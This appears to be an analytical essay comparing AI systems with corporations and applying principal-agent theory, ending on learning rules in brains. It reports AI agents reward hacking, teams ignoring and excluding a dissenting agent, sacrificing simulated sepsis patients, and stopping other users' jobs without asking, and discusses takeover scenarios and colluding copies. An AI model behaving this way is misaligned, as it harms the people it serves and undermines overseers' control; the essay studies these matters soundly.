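Unlike natural selection, corporations have aims and have been subject to laws for centuries, so they seem more similar to a powerful AI system. Writers have used corporations as an analogy in three separate arguments.

According to the misconduct argument, corporations are already powerful artificial agents whose aims conflict with people's, so AI will behave as they do. In *An Existing, Ecologically-Successful Genus of Collectively Intelligent Artificial Creatures*, the computer scientist Kuipers (2012) describes corporations as a second intelligent species on Earth. He thinks a robot takeover is very unlikely, but he fears that corporations could come to keep people much as farmers keep dairy cows, subjugated but not extinct. The novelist Charlie Stross called corporations "slow AIs" in a speech that Boing Boing (2017)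 summarised. He thinks technology billionaires who fear runaway AI are projecting onto computers a fear of their own businesses. The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang, quoted in *Corporations are robots, my friend* (2017), finds it ironic that people hope to give AI good goals when society has "failed to teach corporations a sense of ethics". All three are mainly criticising corporations, so the argument's prediction about AI goes beyond what they defend.

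The coexistence argument is the more optimistic view that societies can live with superintelligent AI as they do with corporations, which have helped to make people much richer and which governments control well enough. The regulation argument is the narrower claim that the tools that restrain corporations, such as liability, boards, audits and licences, will also restrain AI.

### What the word "agent" establishes

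All three arguments treat both sides of the analogy as agents. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021), the philosopher Christian List defines an agent as something that represents how things are, has goals for how they should be, and acts on its surroundings accordingly. A supermarket chain fits this definition. It predicts from its sales records that strawberries will run out by Friday, and it aims to make a profit, so it orders more.

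People said that a company "wants" to enter a market long before anyone compared companies with AI. List argues that this is more than a figure of speech, because economists cannot make sense of what firms do without treating them as goal-directed. By contrast, attributing a goal to a crowd of pedestrians would not better explain its movements. Kuipers adds that Apple fired its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985, which it could not have done if the two were the same agent.

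Some philosophers think collectives have only "aggregated" agency, which is no more than the agency of their members taken together. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) traces this view back to the 1960s. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, point out that anything counts as an agent if we may choose its goal freely. For example, if the goal treats every outcome as equally good, a stone achieves it perfectly. They therefore call an agent non-trivial only if its behaviour changes with its circumstances. This test rules out the stone but not a carmaker that switches to aluminium when steel becomes expensive.

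Goal pursuit is thus a similarity that people could recognise beforehand, as Hesse's first requirement demands, but it is a slight one. List also calls a company an AI system with social instead of electronic hardware, which is possible only because his definition leaves open how the hardware works. Hesse's second requirement concerns how it works, so calling both "agents" cannot settle whether they work by the same causes.

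### From the owners' aims to the firm's conduct

Suppose a bank's shareholders want a higher return. They elect a board, which ties the chief executive's bonus to the profit on loans, and the chief executive gives every branch a target. A loan officer must then decide whether to sell an expensive loan to a pensioner who qualifies for a cheap one. The officer wants to keep the job, but also likes the pensioner and would be ashamed to see the story in the local paper. If enough officers sell such loans, profits rise. Later, a regulator may fine the bank, customers may move to a rival, and the board may look for a new chief executive.

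| Link | Firm | Single trained agent | Match |
|---|---|---|---|
| aims → targets | owners elect a board, which sets pay and targets | developers choose the training data and rewards | partial |
| targets → motives | pay appeals to motives that people already have | gradient descent shapes whatever motives the model has | none |
| motives → conduct | many people have to cooperate, and each can refuse | one system acts | none |
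| conduct → consequences | fines, prison, lost customers | a score during training; after release, mainly consequences for the developer | partial |
| consequences → later conduct | people foresee them, managers lose their jobs, firms fail | developers retrain or withdraw the model | partial |

The most important difference is in the second link. The loan officer's greed, kindness and shame existed before the bank offered a bonus, and the board can only choose which of them to appeal to. Training shapes any motives the model has, rather than appealing to motives that were already there.

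The first link matches better, because on both sides somebody replaces what they want with something they can measure. A board usually watches the share price, which is a proxy for the shareholders' welfare. A company can raise its share price by polluting the river that its shareholders drink from, or by overcharging shareholders who are also its customers. An investor who owns a tenth of each of two airlines loses £100,000 if one gains £5 million by costing the other £6 million.

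Companies have more legal freedom to look beyond profit than people often suppose. A Michigan court held in 1919 that a business exists primarily for the profit of its stockholders. But Kuipers notes that American courts normally presume that directors act in the company's interest, and that a board may spend money on employees or the climate if it can justify this as good for shareholders in the long run. He concludes that corporations can behave responsibly, although many do not.

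Kuipers also says that corporations try to survive and accumulate wealth because they compete, and those that run out of money disappear. He adds in passing that a robot, because people design it, may or may not have a drive to survive. This is a serious problem for the misconduct argument, because the cause he thinks gives corporations this drive need not operate in AI.

A firm's conduct is an even less reliable guide to how an AI would behave because firms are made up of people. Some corporate misconduct comes from human weaknesses that an AI might not have, such as fear of losing a job. Employees also limit how bad a company can get. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives the example of tobacco companies. They have often behaved like psychopaths towards the outside world, but their staff would still object to a plan that killed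 everybody, including themselves. An AI could therefore behave much better or much worse than a tobacco company.

By the five-step test, the conclusion that AI will behave like corporations is neither causal nor non-causal. The analogy does support the weaker conclusion that an agent can hit its measured target while harming the people it was meant to serve. This analogy is non-causal because the conclusion follows from the fact that a target can differ from what it stands for, whatever the agent is made of. It adds little to the similar weak conclusion of the evolution analogy.

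"Slow AI" also has a political use, and there it does resemble Hesse's analogy between father and state. The speaker invites an audience that already fears AI to fear corporations too. The resemblance is incomplete because the harm that companies do is on record and can be checked. But that record is the reason to regulate companies, and the comparison with AI only makes the case more vivid. Some people answer worries about superintelligence by saying that corporations are the real danger. Arbital objects that this changes the subject unless they have first shown that superintelligence is harmless or unlikely.

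### How far beyond a person is a company?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three kinds of superintelligence. Speed superintelligence thinks much faster than people, collective superintelligence combines many lesser minds, and quality superintelligence has better thoughts than any person could. AISafety.info, a website that answers common questions about AI safety, applies these categories to corporations.

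Companies come closest to collective superintelligence, a term Bostrom kept for groups far more powerful than any that exist. A large company can develop a smartphone or run thousands of coffee shops because such work divides into pieces that a person can do. Companies don't have speed superintelligence, since no number of programmers could write an operating system in a minute. They don't have quality superintelligence either, since ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity, which Einstein did largely alone.

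Arbital also argues that combining people's abilities helps more in some tasks than in others. A company playing Go in 2010 could have picked its strongest player, but would not have played far above that player's level. The chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team drawn from the rest of the world. Boeing, by contrast, can design a far better airliner than any of its engineers could alone.

A simple model shows why adding people does so little to improve a company's best idea. Suppose that the quality of each person's idea follows a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20, and that the company always uses the best one. The quality of the best idea then averages about 131 with ten people, 150 with a hundred and 165 with a thousand. With all eight billion people on Earth, it would average only about 228.

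A company gains less from having many people than their number suggests, because colleagues tend to have similar ideas. It can also fail to recognise the best idea. For example, a committee of good Go players would probably have rejected a move that the Go program AlphaGo played in 2016. A commentator took the move for a mistake, but it helped AlphaGo win the game.

| Property | Corporation | Superintelligent agent | Part of the analogy |
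|---|---|---|---|
| goal pursuit | pursues profit and other ends, loosely | pursues goals, possibly more consistently | positive |
| parallel work | divides a task among thousands of people | can divide a task among many copies | positive |
| speed | no faster than people at steps that must follow one another | could be far faster | negative |
| best single thought | about as good as its best member's | better than any person's | negative |
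| copying | has to hire and train each new person | can copy a working system exactly | negative |
| internal conflict | owners, managers and staff want different things | may or may not arise between copies | neutral |
| dependence on human consent | complete | slight, unless people design it in | negative |
| legal liability | the company pays, and its managers may go to prison | falls on developers, owners and users | negative |

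The rows on speed and thought are negative largely because of what "superintelligent" means. They show only that a corporation isn't superintelligent, and leave open whether anybody will build a system that is. For an AI that thinks no faster or better than its users, both rows would move towards the positive analogy.

Internal conflict is a neutral analogy because exact copies do not necessarily cooperate well. According to Arbital, a superintelligence would be expected to run perfectly coordinated copies of itself, but present models don't coordinate this well. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents running on the same model shared limited resources and could complete up to eight jobs. Groups running on a model called Sol completed 6.00 on average. Giving each agent a different number raised this to 7.25, and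 giving all nine the same number lowered it to 5.12. The agents interfered with one another because they reasoned alike, and different numbers gave them a reason to choose differently. Agents running on Haiku made the same choice whatever number they received, so the numbers did not help them.

### Why companies have been manageable

The coexistence argument needs a reason why people have been able to live with corporations, and the table suggests several. Companies can do a great deal of work in a year, but they react slowly, so governments can often keep up. They also need people's consent at every step, and an employee who dislikes a plan can refuse, resign or go to the newspapers.

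Arbital adds that every corporation faces others of equal size, alliances of larger ones, governments and trading partners, all run by people who think at the same speed. Managers also face much of the pressure personally. If a company could gain by murdering a rival's chief executive, the employees who arranged it would risk prison, while most of the profit would go to others. Companies therefore often fail to do what would serve them best, which protects everyone else.

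All of these brakes depend on the people inside the company. A superintelligent agent could react faster than any government and would have no employees who could refuse its orders. It might have rivals of equal strength, though Arbital warns that a two-month lead could become decisive for a system that thinks much faster than people. For such an agent, the coexistence argument fails at the fifth step of the test, because known differences between the agent and a corporation break the link between power and good behaviour.

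Societies also have a worse record of controlling corporations than the argument implies. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost 200 people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, but the courts did not hold anyone responsible to a degree that seemed to fit the harm. Societies have survived such failures because no single company could do unlimited damage, but whether a superintelligence could is in dispute.

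The argument is stronger for AI systems that still need people. If an AI can act only through staff who understand its plans and can refuse to carry them out, the same checks may work for the same reasons, and the conclusion counts as provisionally causal. But people can give up their power to refuse even if the AI never disobeys. For example, a board might let an automated chief executive act without consulting it, because rival boards have done so and a slower company would lose. The system could then follow its instructions and still make many trade-offs that the board would have refused.

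### Which tools of regulation carry over?

Part of the regulation argument does not depend on an analogy. Most developers of advanced AI are companies, so a government can fine, license or inspect them, or make them pay for damage, as it does with a drug manufacturer. These tools act on the people who build and sell the system.

Responsibility is harder to assign when the system itself acts in ways that nobody intended. List compares this with the ferry disaster. A system can cause harm even when its designers, owners and operators were all reasonably careful, and their combined responsibility is then less than we would assign to a person who had done the same thing. He calls this a responsibility gap. For companies, he proposes holding the company itself responsible, as well as its members. For AI, he proposes that regulators allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems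 can act as moral agents or somebody has agreed to accept liability.

*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a reply to List, rejects this condition. It argues that requiring a "moral" AI is too demanding when a system's quality can be checked in other ways. It adds that a group's agreement to take on liability can plausibly fill the gap only if there is an independent case for holding that group responsible.

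Another difficulty is that people make up a company but only cause an AI system to exist, a difference that one of List's footnotes helps to explain. A fine on a company reaches people who can quickly change its conduct, whereas a developer who is fined still has to change the AI and may not know how. Fining the AI itself would be pointless unless it wanted the money. List compares an AI's designers to parents, whom we don't normally hold responsible for what their grown-up children do.

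Kuipers sees a similar problem with corporations, which he thinks cannot feel shame or guilt. He suggests that a company should draw on its human members' moral sense instead of suppressing it for profit. A single AI has no such members, so somebody would have to give it a moral sense through training, which is the original alignment problem.

So the verdict on the regulation argument depends on the tool. Fines and prison sentences work through people's fear of loss, and the conclusion that they would deter an AI directly is neither causal nor non-causal. Audits, separation of duties and clear assignment of responsibility depend less on fear, and could work for the same reasons in an AI as in a firm if the AI is organised enough like one.

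### When the AI is itself an organisation

In 2012 Kuipers imagined a corporation with no humans in it, perhaps in finance. Researchers have since built small versions. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave the same tasks to a single AI agent and to teams of agents that ran on the same model. Ten of the twelve tasks were requests to a consultancy, based on real cases in which American regulators had penalised companies. One was about how a regional bank could grow its profits. It was based on the case of Countrywide, a lender that had increased its profits by discriminating against some borrowers and later paid $335 million as a result.

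With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams' proposals served the client's business goals better than the single agents' proposals but were less ethical. People rated 74 of the proposals for ethics on a scale from 0 to 1, and the teams averaged 0.38 and the single agents 0.72. In the transcripts, the teams behaved rather like a bad company. Agents with narrow jobs, such as financial projections, did not consider ethics. When an agent with a broader role raised concerns by email, other agents ignored them and then left that agent out of later emails.

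This result does not hold for all AI teams. With Claude Opus 4.5, the ethical gap nearly closed in the consultancy but remained as large as before in a task about recommending news. The GPT models that Shen and colleagues tested showed little or no gap.

Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause. One agent acted as project manager and divided a programming job among eight coders. The program had to decide which of 100 hospital patients to treat for sepsis, at $4,000 for each patient treated and $500 for each one sent home. The instructions asked the team to catch at least 95% of the 28 sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient. The team could not do both, so the experiment measured which goal it put first. Catching 27 cases costs at least $1,445 per patient, while $1,000 per patient pays for treating only 14 people, which leaves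 at least half of the patients with sepsis to die.

Teams sacrificed more patients than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for a team than for a single agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7, 35 for Opus 4.6, and five or less for two less capable models. In a second task, recommending news without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer could not have predicted either result by testing one agent.

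Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the psychological term for people's tendency to leave a problem to others who are present. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it missed patients, and to try to fix it when they did notice. For a team to test the program less often than a lone agent, each member must be much less likely to test it. If a lone agent tests it 90% of the time, a team of nine agents who decide independently will match that rate if each has a 23% chance of testing it.

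Single agents caught an average of 24 percentage points more cases than teams across five models. Among runs that were alike in testing, noticing and fixing, the difference was 4 points. Another AI model labelled these behaviours knowing how each run had ended, which could have influenced its labels. However, it had to quote evidence for each one. In the news task, the same behaviours explained the gap consistently for only one model.

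Better evidence comes from changing the supposed cause. When the manager made one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to alter any file, the share of cases the teams caught rose by 26 percentage points. Adding a written statement of the safety requirements raised the gain to 32 points. The statement alone raised the share by 15 points, apparently by making every coder more cautious, since it didn't lead to more testing. Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

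In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied a looser kind of group, in which each agent works for a different person. They wrote 77 scenarios in four settings and compared these teams with a single coordinator that served everyone. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. Teams of Claude Opus 5 agents achieved 7% of the best possible value when they could not message one another and 30% when they could, while the coordinator achieved 64%.

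Many agents did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, although the larger teams also had different jobs to do. GPT and Qwen agents, by contrast, often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. The group usually scored higher in runs with such interference, so efficiency conflicted with respect for other users.

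Different remedies worked in different settings because the failures had different causes. Adding an agent to lead the team and rank jobs by value made groups of four and eight outperform the coordinator. In a medical clinic, firmer instructions about urgent bookings raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, compared with 84.3% for the coordinator. When agents shared a food order or a holiday booking, putting a leader in charge of the checkout made almost no difference. The problem there was that an agent often paid before reading the others' messages. Blocking payment until it had read them fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, while rerunning them without the block fixed 46%.

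These experiments change the verdict for one conclusion, that dividing a task in a company or an AI team can leave each member with only a part, so that harm goes unnoticed or uncorrected. Anyone who has worked in a large office could recognise the similarity without a theory. The division is a cause of the failure in both cases, and when researchers altered it in the AI teams, the outcome improved. The analogy between firms and organisations of AI agents is therefore causal for this conclusion, but only provisionally, because the evidence comes from a few tasks and from some models more than others. An office worker may stay silent from fear of the boss, while an agent may be following instructions to write one part of a program, so a remedy that works by removing fear may not work for agents.

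This does not support the coexistence argument, because an organisation of AI agents still lacks the human staff who slow a company down and can refuse to take part. It gives some support to the regulation argument, because clear responsibility worked in programs as it is supposed to work in firms. But someone has to be able to assign that responsibility, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that there may be no one who can when agents with different owners meet by chance.

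Naming a safety lead also assumes that the agent chosen cares about safety. Srinivasan and colleagues used the behavior of a single, well-behaved agent as their standard and brought the teams' behavior back to that standard. A company can appoint an auditor whose background and interests differ from those of the staff. But every agent in these teams ran on the same model, so a safety lead would share any fault that training had given the others.

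## What mathematics do firms and trained agents share?

A bank that pays its loan officers for profitable loans sees the results but not everything the officers did to get them. Economists call this a principal–agent problem. The bank is the principal, which wants a job done, and the loan officer is the agent, who does it. In the standard version, which *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* (2026) sets out, the principal gets the benefit of the work while the agent puts in the effort. Economists call the resulting conflict moral hazard, and the usual remedy is a contract that pays for results.

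AI researchers have borrowed the principal-agent model, with the developer as principal, the AI system as agent and the reward as contract. The borrowed model works well for conclusions about how an agent divides limited resources, but many other results in agency theory depend on facts about employees, such as wanting money, that may not be true of a trained system.

### When the contract pays for one task out of two

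In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) asked what happens when a job has several parts and the principal can measure only some of them. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a bonus may lead teachers to neglect both.

In the model, a teacher spends effort t₁ on basic skills and t₂ on creative thinking, at a personal cost C(t₁, t₂). The school sees only a test result, which is t₁ plus luck. It pays a fixed salary β and a bonus α for each unit of the result. The teacher's choice maximises

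αt₁ + β − C(t₁, t₂) − ½rα²σ²

where σ² is the variance of the luck and r measures the teacher's dislike of risk. The last term is the amount of money that would make up for an uncertain income.

Suppose that the teacher enjoys some creative teaching and does it without a bonus, but each extra hour on basic skills displaces k hours of it. If luck plays no part, the best bonus for the school is

α = B₁ − kB₂

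where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the school of one more hour of each kind of teaching. With values of 10 and 12 and k = ½, the best bonus is 4 an hour, although the hour itself is worth 10. Luck lowers the bonus further if the teacher dislikes risk.

Sometimes it is best to pay no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the work finishes on time but not whether it is careful, and careless work is worthless. A builder on a fixed fee who is content to work 40 hours has no reason to prefer speed to care, and will divide the time as the owner asks. If the owner adds even a small bonus for speed, the builder will spend all the time on speed. The fixed fee is therefore better, even when the builder doesn't mind risk.

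### One budget, two readings

The core of this argument holds without wages or builders. Suppose an agent divides a budget of 100 between a and b, and the true value of the result is √a + √b, so each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The best split is 50 and 50, which has a true value of about 14.1. If the reward depends only on a, the split that maximizes the reward is 100 and 0, which has a true value of 10.

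For a firm, the budget is a manager's hours in a month. The manager spends *a* hours selling and *b* hours training new staff, and the firm pays commission on sales. For an AI system, the budget is the computation it can spend on writing a program. It spends *a* on passing the developers' tests and *b* on checking cases the tests leave out, and the reward depends on the tests.

The loss is the same in both cases, but the builder's remedy works only for the firm. A firm can drop the commission, pay a salary and ask for 50 hours of each task. In training, a constant reward gives gradient descent no slope to follow, so the model's habits stay as they were. That is acceptable only if earlier training has already taught the model to divide its work sensibly when asked.

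### What happens to whatever the proxy omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) extends the argument to any number of things that people value. It assumes that the world has L such attributes and that true utility rises with each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point one attribute can rise only if another falls. Each attribute also has a lowest possible level. The system maximizes the proxy it receives, which rises with some of the attributes but omits at least one.

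If this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest level. Otherwise, the system could raise its score by converting a little of an omitted attribute into something the proxy includes, so the process would not have converged.

This need not leave people worse off. If the budget starts mostly unused, with 10 each for a and b, its value is 6.3, and even the bad proxy raises that value to 10. If the budget starts with 10 for a and 90 for b, the value first climbs from 12.6 to 14.1 and then falls to 10. A developer who checked only while the value was rising would conclude that the proxy worked. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in a model of a recommendation system whose proxy counted advertising revenue and engagement quality, but not content diversity or community well-being.

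Their main theorem gives the condition for unlimited losses. If moving far enough in any direction leads to a state of the world that is either impossible or very bad, and an omitted attribute can fall far enough, then optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level. Without the first condition, this guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

In the budget example, the loss stops at 10 because b cannot fall below zero. Suppose b can go into debt, and each unit of debt frees a unit for a but subtracts 1 from the true value. With b at −100, the agent has 200 to spend on a, and the true value is √200 − 100, or about −86. With b at −10,000, the true value is about −9,900. Each extra unit spent on a adds less than the one before, while each extra unit of debt still subtracts 1.

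One solution is to stop the system from changing anything that the proxy omits. Another is to keep revising the proxy. When a is 10 and b is 90, an extra unit of a is worth three times as much as an extra unit of b, so rewarding a alone is a good policy until the split reaches 50 and 50, when the developer has to notice and stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that revising the proxy in this way can guarantee improvement, but only if the system wastes nothing, changes the world slowly compared with how fast people react, and does not prevent people from changing its proxy.

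The theorem applies to whatever is doing the optimising, such as a program that searches for the highest proxy score. It may not apply directly to a trained model, which can learn to pursue something other than its reward, as the agent that ignored the coin did. In that case, the mathematics describes which behaviour training favours, but not what the model will do in new conditions.

### Agents that partly share the principal's aims

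Few employees care only about their bonus, and a model may likewise have learned to pursue more than its score. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, allow for this in a version of the multitask model with a fixed budget and no wages. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how much the score drives the agent's behaviour, and the principal's real aims drive the rest. With λ = ½ and equal weights, the agent in the budget example acts as though it were maximising √a + ½√b, so it chooses 80 and 20, worth 13.4. With λ = 0.9 it chooses about 99 and 1, worth 10.9.

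They prove that whatever the evaluation leaves out never gets more than its best share, and in examples like this one gets less. They conclude that reward hacking is unavoidable under any finite evaluation. The proof is sound, but it assumes that the score has some influence beyond the principal's real aims. The loss depends on the strength of that influence, λ, and is negligible when λ is small.

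Wang and Huang also claim, wrongly, that a measured aspect gets too little effort whenever its reward weight is below its true weight. If λ stays at ½ and the reward for a is half its true weight, the agent maximises 0.75√a + 0.5√b. It still gives about 69 of the 100 to a, which is too much. Whether a gets too much effort depends on how its reward compares with the reward for b, which is zero.

They also argue that the problem grows as AI systems get more tools, because tools interact in pairs. If every pair matters, 10 tools create 55 things to check and 100 tools create 5,050. A developer who can check five things per tool covers 91% of them with 10 tools and 10% with 100 tools. The harm may not grow as fast, since many of the unchecked pairs may be unimportant.

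### Vases and implied terms

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) argue in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* that developers who try to avoid these problems by rewarding everything that matters will routinely fail, for much the same reasons that people cannot write complete contracts. Nobody can foresee every situation, thinking through the foreseeable ones takes a lot of effort, and some things that matter are too hard to describe or verify. For example, OpenAI rewarded a system for points in a boat-racing game, and it learned to go in circles hitting the targets that gave points instead of finishing the race.

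One remedy economists propose for some incomplete contracts is to sell the firm to the agent. A manager who owns the shop has a reason to train the staff, look after customers and repair the roof, even if no contract mentions these tasks. This works because the owner already wants money and these tasks affect profit. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that the equivalent for AI is to give the system the true human utility function, which is what developers could not write down.

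Their most important argument is that shared norms and courts fill the gaps in a contract. Suppose a contract pays for each box carried across a room, and one day a vase stands in the way. A robot whose reward counts only boxes will knock it over. A human worker will walk round it, though the contract doesn't mention vases, because the worker expects that breaking it would mean paying for the damage, losing the job or feeling ashamed. If there is a dispute, a court can decide what the contract implied. Without these norms and courts, people would be much less willing to sign incomplete contracts.

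A fixed rule against breaking vases would not replace these institutions. If the boxes contain urgent medical equipment, breaking the vase may be right, unless the patients consider the vase sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore want AI systems to predict whether a community would condemn an action in a given situation, and to count that condemnation against the action.

Language models have made judgements about such cases easier to predict, because human text contains many of them. It is harder to make a model count a bad judgement against an action. A worker who broke the rules could expect a penalty, but the models in the reward-hacking experiments lost no reward when they used forbidden loopholes.

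### Four missing assumptions

Agency theory also assumes four things about employees that have no obvious counterpart in a trained system.

| Assumption | Employee | Trained system | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| wages | wants money to spend on other things | a reward changes its parameters and buys nothing | what incentives cost the principal |
| risk aversion | may prefer a certain £50 to an even chance of £0 or £120 | training for the highest average reward prefers the gamble | weaker bonuses where luck matters more |
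| dislike of effort | gets tired and values free time | has limited computation but need not mind using it | how much work the agent does in total |
| option to quit | leaves if another job is better | has no other job | the lowest pay the agent will accept |

Some researchers propose substitutes. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) treats the reward as a contract and adds a term that favours varied answers, so that the model does not put all its probability on the highest-scoring one. The term can play a mathematical role similar to a cost of effort, though nothing in the model need resemble tiredness. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) assumes that an AI agent maximises its payment minus its costs, and notes that this partly confuses the agent with the company that provides it. The ordinary theory holds for the company, because it earns money and can refuse a contract.

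Incentives for AI agents can be more powerful than wages because the rewards cost no money. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) show in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control* that if AI agents hold suitably different beliefs about one another, a designer can bring about any outcome by scoring their reports about each other and making the rewards large enough. An employer who tried this with wages could run out of money. But the result assumes that the agents want the reward. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) treats this as something to measure, because a contract is an incentive only if the agent's behaviour can respond to it.

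*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) shows how much can depend on such an assumption. In its model, firms' AI agents divide their computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task that raises a proxy score. When agents everywhere divert capacity, firms need fewer workers and wages fall. Cheaper labour makes each remaining unit of useful AI work more profitable, so the agents divert less than they otherwise would. Diversion also raises the risk of a disaster that would reduce profits but not the proxy score, and this risk weakens the wage effect. Falling wages restrain the agents only because Pinter assumes that they value their firm's profit as well as the score. If they valued only the score, they would divert all their capacity whatever happened to wages, just as the agent in the budget example gives everything to a.

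The conclusion that unrewarded work loses out requires a limited budget, uses that compete for it, and a process that pushes the score up. It doesn't depend on the four assumptions. It can fail if the uses help each other. Clear code, for instance, may make a program easier both to test and to repair. The exact figures, such as the split of 80 and 20, are purely formal by the five-step test, because they hold only where the same equation does. The general conclusion is non-causal, because anyone can see that a teacher and a program judged by tests share the three conditions, and the conclusion follows from those conditions by arithmetic.

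Advice about the size of bonuses, the benefits of a fixed salary or selling the firm depends on facts about employees. It applies to AI only where somebody has found a substitute for those facts that works in the same way.

### Is agency theory reassuring about AI?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks the theory counts against some fears about AI. His *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* responds to a scenario by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, in which AI systems pursue easily measured goals, such as profit, until people lose control of where society is going. In the scenario, some of these systems also seek influence for its own sake. Hanson reads this as a prediction of enormous agency rents, the extra gains that agents can keep because their principals cannot see everything the agents know and do.

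Economists have studied agency problems for decades and, according to Hanson, usually find modest rents. They have not found that smarter agents are worse, even though their models typically assume "perfectly rational and thus infinitely smart agents". Hanson imagines a twelve-year-old monarch who needs advisers, and doubts that the child would be better off with stupid ones. He concludes that anyone who thinks AI is radically different should have to argue for it.

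Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson replied in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). They asked Christiano, who did not expect unusually high rents. In his scenario, AI systems earn ordinary rents and later use them to gain influence or fight people. Agency theory models how much an agent can keep, but not how the agent later uses it.

For sudden accidents, Carlier and Davidson think the theory is uninformative for a different reason. The fear is that an AI will find a harmful action its designers never imagined, but nearly all the models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. They also found only two models in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. Most models also assume that courts will enforce the contract, which might not hold for an AI too powerful to punish.

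Hanson answered that real employers are often unaware of what their employees could do. He argued that if models without this unawareness explained real cases badly, economists would have had every reason to improve them. Carlier and Davidson replied that the economists they had consulted found models of unawareness uninteresting, because the conclusions follow almost directly from the assumptions. Hanson pointed out that the same is true of supply and demand, which is still useful.

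Hanson is right that the theory does not predict a catastrophe, but it offers little reassurance. The monarch's advisers have rivals, and courts or an army may restrain them. Carlier and Davidson note that protectors have killed kings. On the five-step test, the conclusion that AI's rents will stay modest is neither causal nor non-causal, because the limits on employees' rents come partly from institutions that might not restrain a very capable AI.

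New models could help to answer how large the rents would be for systems that people can still restrain. Carlier and Davidson expect rents to rise if AI's work becomes harder to monitor, and to fall if developers can easily copy an AI and make the copies compete. But Hanson's own list of factors that worsen agency problems includes easy coordination among agents, and copies of one model might collude more easily than rival employees do.

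## Does the brain learn by the same causes as gradient descent?

Artificial neural networks began as simplified models of nerve cells, so a brain seems a closer match for a trained AI model than a species or a company does. In both, many simple units pass signals through connections, which in the brain are called synapses. Learning consists largely of changes in the strengths of these connections, which in an AI model are called weights. This likeness is easy to recognise, but Hesse's second requirement concerns what causes the strengths to change.

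### The rule behind blocking

In a conditioning experiment, an animal learns that a cue, such as a light, predicts food. The psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed in 1972 that the animal's expectation changes after each trial by

ΔV = η(λ − ΣV)

Here V is the strength of the expectation that one cue produces, ΣV is the total for all the cues present, λ is the strength that the food can support, and η is a learning rate. The term in brackets, λ − ΣV, is the prediction error. The same rule follows from gradient descent if the loss is half the squared error, ½(λ − ΣV)². For any cue that is present, the slope of this loss with respect to V is −(λ − ΣV), so a downhill step changes V by η(λ − ΣV).

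Suppose that λ is 1 and η is 0.2. When the light appears alone before food, its V rises to 0.2, then 0.36, and approaches 1. The experimenter then adds a tone to the light and gives the same food. The light already predicts the food fully, so the error is zero and the tone gains nothing. Leon Kamin demonstrated this effect, called blocking, in rats in the 1960s. If the light and the tone are both new when they are presented together, the V of each rises to 0.2, then 0.32, then 0.39, and approaches 0.5, where the total is 1. A rule that only counted how often the tone came before food would give the tone the same strength in both cases.

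Psychology and AI match here because psychology influenced AI. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* (Dudhabhate and Costa, 2026) recounts how experiments on animals inspired equations of this kind, which then informed the learning algorithms that engineers wrote for machines.

However, people adjust their learning rates. In *Two time scales of adaptation in human learning rates*, Simoens, Braem and colleagues (2025) had 50 people play a game in which they dropped a cage into the sea to catch crabs. In some places the crabs kept appearing near the same spot, so it was best to move the cage almost all the way to where they had last been. In others the crabs scattered widely, and a smaller move was better. Players made smaller corrections as they got to know a place, and they gradually learned which places needed a large first correction. A model with adjustable learning rates fitted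 their choices better than the fixed-rate rule, and a second experiment with 53 people gave similar results. Simoens and colleagues compare this with the Adam optimizer, which also adjusts its steps. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* (2026) reviews attentional models, in which the learning rate can differ from cue to cue. In one version it rises for reliable cues, and in another for uncertain ones.

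The error term may need changing too. *Data driven equation discovery reveals nonlinear reinforcement learning in humans* describes a rule in which a reward counts for less when people expect little and a missing reward counts for more when they expect a lot. This rule predicted behaviour better than traditional models did in eight of nine published datasets.

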